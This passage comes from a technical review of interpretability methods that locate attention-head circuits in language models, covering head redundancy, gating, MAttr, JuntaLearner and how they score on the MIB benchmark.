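The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Bair and colleagues look for a few heads whose removal does a lot of damage, and measuring each head's individual effect is evidently enough to find them. Butler and colleagues remove many heads from the same few layers and want the model to keep working. The value of a head then depends on which others are left, and a separate weight for each head cannot represent this.

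Success at locating heads is also weak evidence that interactions are small. A search that ablates 2% of heads gives almost no weight to redundant pairs, and the follow-up test checks only whether the heads found matter, so the search would succeed even if the model contained many such pairs. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. A linear fit ranked the heads well, but removing the top ones left more of the behaviour intact than it would have if their effects were additive.

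Removing a capability completely, for example to make a model safer, is harder than locating it. With its five maths heads ablated, Llama-3.1-8B still solves more than a third of the GSM8K problems. The remaining ability may come from backups, from many heads with small effects, or from the MLP layers, and the original ranking isn't enough to tell which. Repeating the 100-query search with the five heads ablated would be a first test for backups that takes little compute, and it uses the same principle as conditional co-ablation.

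## Methods that learn which sets to patch, and how they score on benchmarks

The random ablations in the previous section follow a fixed design, so many queries test sets that contain no important head. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 instead learn which sets to ablate. Each gives every component an adjustable number, ablates components according to those numbers, and adjusts the numbers using the gradient of the score. As in attribution patching, one backward pass computes the gradient for every component, but here the model is partly ablated, so a backup such as B in the H-P-B example can be active.

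### One gate per head

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. The method freezes the model's weights and adjusts the gates so that the model predicts a task's text as well as possible. A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the task may need the head or nothing in the fit may have pushed the gate lower. The method therefore continues the fit twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays near 1 despite pressure towards 0, and interferes if its gate stays near 0 despite pressure towards 1. A head is irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure in both runs.

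The result depends on the random seed. The table shows the share of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that facilitate each task over ten runs.

| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Maths | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sub-circuits that overlap little and are each sufficient for the task. Similarly, in the H-P-B example, some runs would keep {H, P} and others {H, B}.

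Some of the variation must be noise. If a head had a 10% chance per run of a spuriously high gate, it would have a 65% chance of appearing in the last column. But the selection of heads is not purely random. On syntax, about a quarter of heads facilitate in a typical run, and if each run picked that many at random, 95% of heads would appear at least once. A more direct way to look for redundant partners would be to check which heads never facilitate in the same run.

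Different circuits can reflect the same route through the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying the prompts and how common their tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. On this task, many of the edges that differ between runs are evidently dispensable rather than halves of a redundant pair.

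### One ranking for every circuit size

Gates describe a single circuit, whose size depends on the pressure. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train a ranking that an experimenter can cut at any size. Their method, MAttr, starts with a score of zero for each of N components and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random budget k between 1 and N − 1.
2. Convert each score sᵢ into a weight σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and c is the number that makes the weights sum to k.
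3. Blend each component's output with its value from the corrupted prompt. A weight of 1 leaves the component intact and a weight of 0 patches it completely.
4. Adjust the scores to raise the logit difference.

A larger budget raises every weight, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones. Arora and colleagues prove that the first update is on average a form of integrated gradients that gives most weight to half-patched states. Later updates differ because the scores learned so far determine how much of each component is patched. When learning was effectively switched off, MAttr's benchmark score fell by about a third, to roughly the level of integrated gradients.

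MAttr keeps a set intact and patches the rest, which makes it harder to find both members of a redundant pair. With H intact, the score in the H-P-B example is p + b − pb, where p and b are the weights of P and B. For a fixed p + b, this score is highest when one weight is as large as possible. If P's weight is slightly larger early on, the gap therefore tends to grow, leaving B among the idle heads. A method that patches the chosen set would instead maximise pb, where p and b are now the amounts by which P and B are ablated, and for a fixed total this is highest when the two amounts are equal.

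### JuntaLearner

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, introduce a method that patches the chosen set. They call it JuntaLearner, after the term in computer science for a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. Every head starts with an inclusion score of zero. Each training step then does the following:

1. Draw several sets of k heads. For each set, add fresh random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every inclusion score and take the k heads with the highest totals. Heads with high scores are likely to be drawn, but others still get a chance.
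2. For each set, optionally choose some later heads as "witnesses" and hold them at their clean values, so that they can't compensate.
3. Patch the whole set with values from the corrupted prompt, let the remaining heads recompute, and measure the drop in the logit difference.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the inclusion scores in favour of sets that cause a larger drop. Choosing a head is all or nothing and has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation of the choice.

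The set size shrinks during training. On Llama-3.1-8B it falls from 142 heads to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7. Training moves to the next size early if the ranking has settled. Large sets can reveal joint effects, and smaller sets help isolate the heads responsible for them.

At the start, about 12% of sets of 142 heads contain P but not H. In those sets, B has a non-zero gradient whether or not B is in the set, assuming the damage varies smoothly as in the formula. If three heads are fully redundant, one of them has a gradient only when the set contains the other two, which happens in 1.9% of sets. In a redundant group of ten, the set must contain the other nine, which happens in one set in 66 million. JuntaLearner should therefore handle small groups well, but it has the same difficulty with large ones as other random designs.

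Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute the final ranking by adding up each head's recorded gradients, after rescaling every step and limiting outliers. They don't use the inclusion scores because the optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the typical size of that head's recent gradients, which hides the difference between large and small effects. They say the method avoids first-order approximations, and it does measure the effect of each set exactly. But gradients can still give a head the wrong rank, for example where attention is saturated.

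For T steps, B sets per step and P prompt pairs, training takes

T × B × P

forward and backward passes. The number of heads does not appear in this formula, whereas the cost of exact single-head patching grows with it. Nothing proves that the same number of steps is enough for a larger model, though, and the runs took up to 90 steps on the two smaller models and up to 150 on Llama. There is also no theorem that the ranking will include a hidden group. Even if P and B both rank highly, the ranking doesn't identify them as partners, so the experimenter still has to test them together.

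### What witnesses can and cannot reveal

Witnesses are components held at their clean values while others are ablated. They are meant to handle preemption, where a backup component B is dormant until component P fails. Holding B at its clean, dormant value while ablating P breaks the behaviour and reveals P's role. In GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects, patching the three name movers together lowers the logit difference by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. Averaged over random choices of witnesses, the drops are 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

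Freezing B at its clean value doesn't help if P and B both contribute in the intact model, because that value includes B's full contribution. Ablating P still does no damage, and only patching the two together will reveal them.

Holding witnesses at their clean values can also hide real effects. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 work by changing where the name mover heads attend, so patching an S-inhibition head loses most of its effect if the name movers stay at their clean values. Patching a head while holding every later head at its clean value measures little more than the patched head's direct effect on the output.

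### The benchmark and its two summaries

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same models and tasks. Its circuit track covers indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The evaluation builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and patches everything outside each circuit with values from another prompt. If m is the logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

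f = (m(circuit) − m(everything patched)) / (m(full model) − m(everything patched)).

The benchmark summarizes the curve of f across circuit sizes in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR suits finding components that help the model do a task, while CMD suits explaining the model's whole algorithm, including any parts that work against the correct answer.

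Among the first methods tested, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did best on average. Exact patching of each edge separately did surprisingly badly in some cases. On the indirect-object task, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG reached 0.02. On a small model with a planted circuit, it identified the true edges worse than a random ranking did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, and that the edges' separate effects may predict their joint effects poorly. Plain EAP also estimates separate effects but reached 0.15 in Qwen-2.5, so the small number of examples probably explains much of the failure.

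MAttr later took first place on the public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so MAttr's circuits produce a much larger logit difference than the full model. They can do this by leaving out components that reduce this difference, such as GPT-2's negative name movers.

Overshoot raises CPR but makes CMD worse, because CMD can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1. The circuits with by far the highest CPR therefore have an average CMD of at least 4.6, which is much worse than the score of about 0.7 for random rankings.

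Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problem of overshoot and identify another, which is that CPR measures circuit size on a linear scale, so half of its range covers circuits that contain more than half of the model. They propose a measure called compactness, which puts circuit size on a logarithmic scale and is based on how often the circuit still prefers the right answer. For circuits made of edges, MAttr had a higher average CPR than EAP-IG on the validation data (6.59 compared with 1.56) but a lower compactness (0.83 compared with 0.93). Training more often with small budgets improves MAttr's compactness but lowers its CPR slightly.

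Scores also depend on which edges count as part of a circuit. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of each chosen component, while others keep only the chosen edges. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, keeping all the outgoing edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Removing the circuit

Faithfulness does not show whether the model depends on a circuit, because a backup outside the circuit may be able to replace it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also patch the circuit itself and leave the rest of the model free to respond. They use two measures:

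- The removal effect, which they call "kill", is the resulting damage divided by the damage from patching all the heads.
- The net effect is the removal effect, capped at 1, minus the average damage to other tasks from patching the same heads.

The removal effect is a better test for redundancy, but with this measure too, a ranking that puts critical heads first can score well even if it misses a redundant pair. In the H-P-B example, a ranking that puts H first scores 1 wherever it places P and B.

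Vaidyanathan and colleagues summarise each measure by averaging it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight, and capping it at 1, so that overshoot gets no extra credit. The table gives these averages for GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, addition, repeating a sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. "Signed" rankings start with the heads whose ablation does the most damage. The other ranking for exact patching treats harmful and helpful effects alike.

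| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Net effect | Lowest net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Exact single-head patching, by size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
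| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The default setting beats exact patching by only 0.01 on removal, while sorting the exact effects by sign instead of size improves the removal score by 0.08. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also chose the default by its median score on the same five tasks, which gives it a slight advantage over a method with nothing to tune. The tuned scores are even more optimistic because they use the best setting for each task and measure. On Llama, however, the default had a better average score across the tasks than every attribution baseline on all three measures.

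### How the measure decides the winner

MAttr beat the JuntaLearner default on faithfulness in eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. The default did better on removal in 12 and on net effect in 13, as expected given the heads each method patches during training.

EAP-IG's results show why damage to other tasks matters. On Qwen3, its signed ranking matched the best methods on removal for four of the five tasks, but its net effect was negative on three. Its top heads for different tasks overlapped more than twice as much as those from exact patching. Many of EAP-IG's top heads probably contribute to many tasks, like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues excluded from their lists.

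Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran JuntaLearner once, without tuning, on the 12 model-task pairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and compared it with the MAttr circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, with 1 − CMD summing to 9.1 over the 12 pairs, compared with 1.0 for MAttr. When faithfulness was capped and averaged on a logarithmic scale, MAttr led again because its curve rose earlier. JuntaLearner led on removal and net effect under all three summaries.

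The choice of summary score can change which ranking does better, even when overshoot is small. For subject-verb agreement on Qwen3, one ranking recovered the behaviour gradually from the smallest circuits onwards. A second recovered nothing until the circuit contained about 1% of the heads, and then overshot. The second ranking did better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD, but the first did better on the logarithmic average (0.76 against 0.59).

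### Do sets and witnesses explain the gains?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard the shrinking set size as the clearest evidence that interactions matter. They estimated the effect of each setting by fitting a statistical model to their training runs. Starting with large sets gave better results than training on single heads throughout, on all three measures and all three models. But each of the nine differences was smaller than one standard deviation of the statistical model's uncertainty, so the evidence is weak, though consistent.

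Witness pinning had mixed results. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three measures on GPT-2 and Llama by about 0.6 standard deviations. On Qwen3, it lowered removal by 1.8 and faithfulness by 2.5 but raised the net effect by 0.7, and the settings with the best net effect on all five Qwen3 tasks used witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads with several functions, but they did not test this. The default scores in the table come from settings without witnesses for all three models.

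### Measured running times

On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching of all 1,024 heads took 97 minutes. Across all timed runs on Llama, training was four to seven times faster than exact patching. On GPT-2 and Qwen3, where exact patching takes only seconds to minutes, training was two to eight times slower.

The comparison also depends on the implementation and the prompts, since Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation tested every head of the same model in only six minutes.

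Tuning can take up all the time saved, as it did for the Lasso. On Llama's slowest task, exact patching takes as long as six or seven JuntaLearner runs, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried 158 configurations on Llama. Using their default configuration avoids this search, but they chose it for attention heads on five particular tasks.
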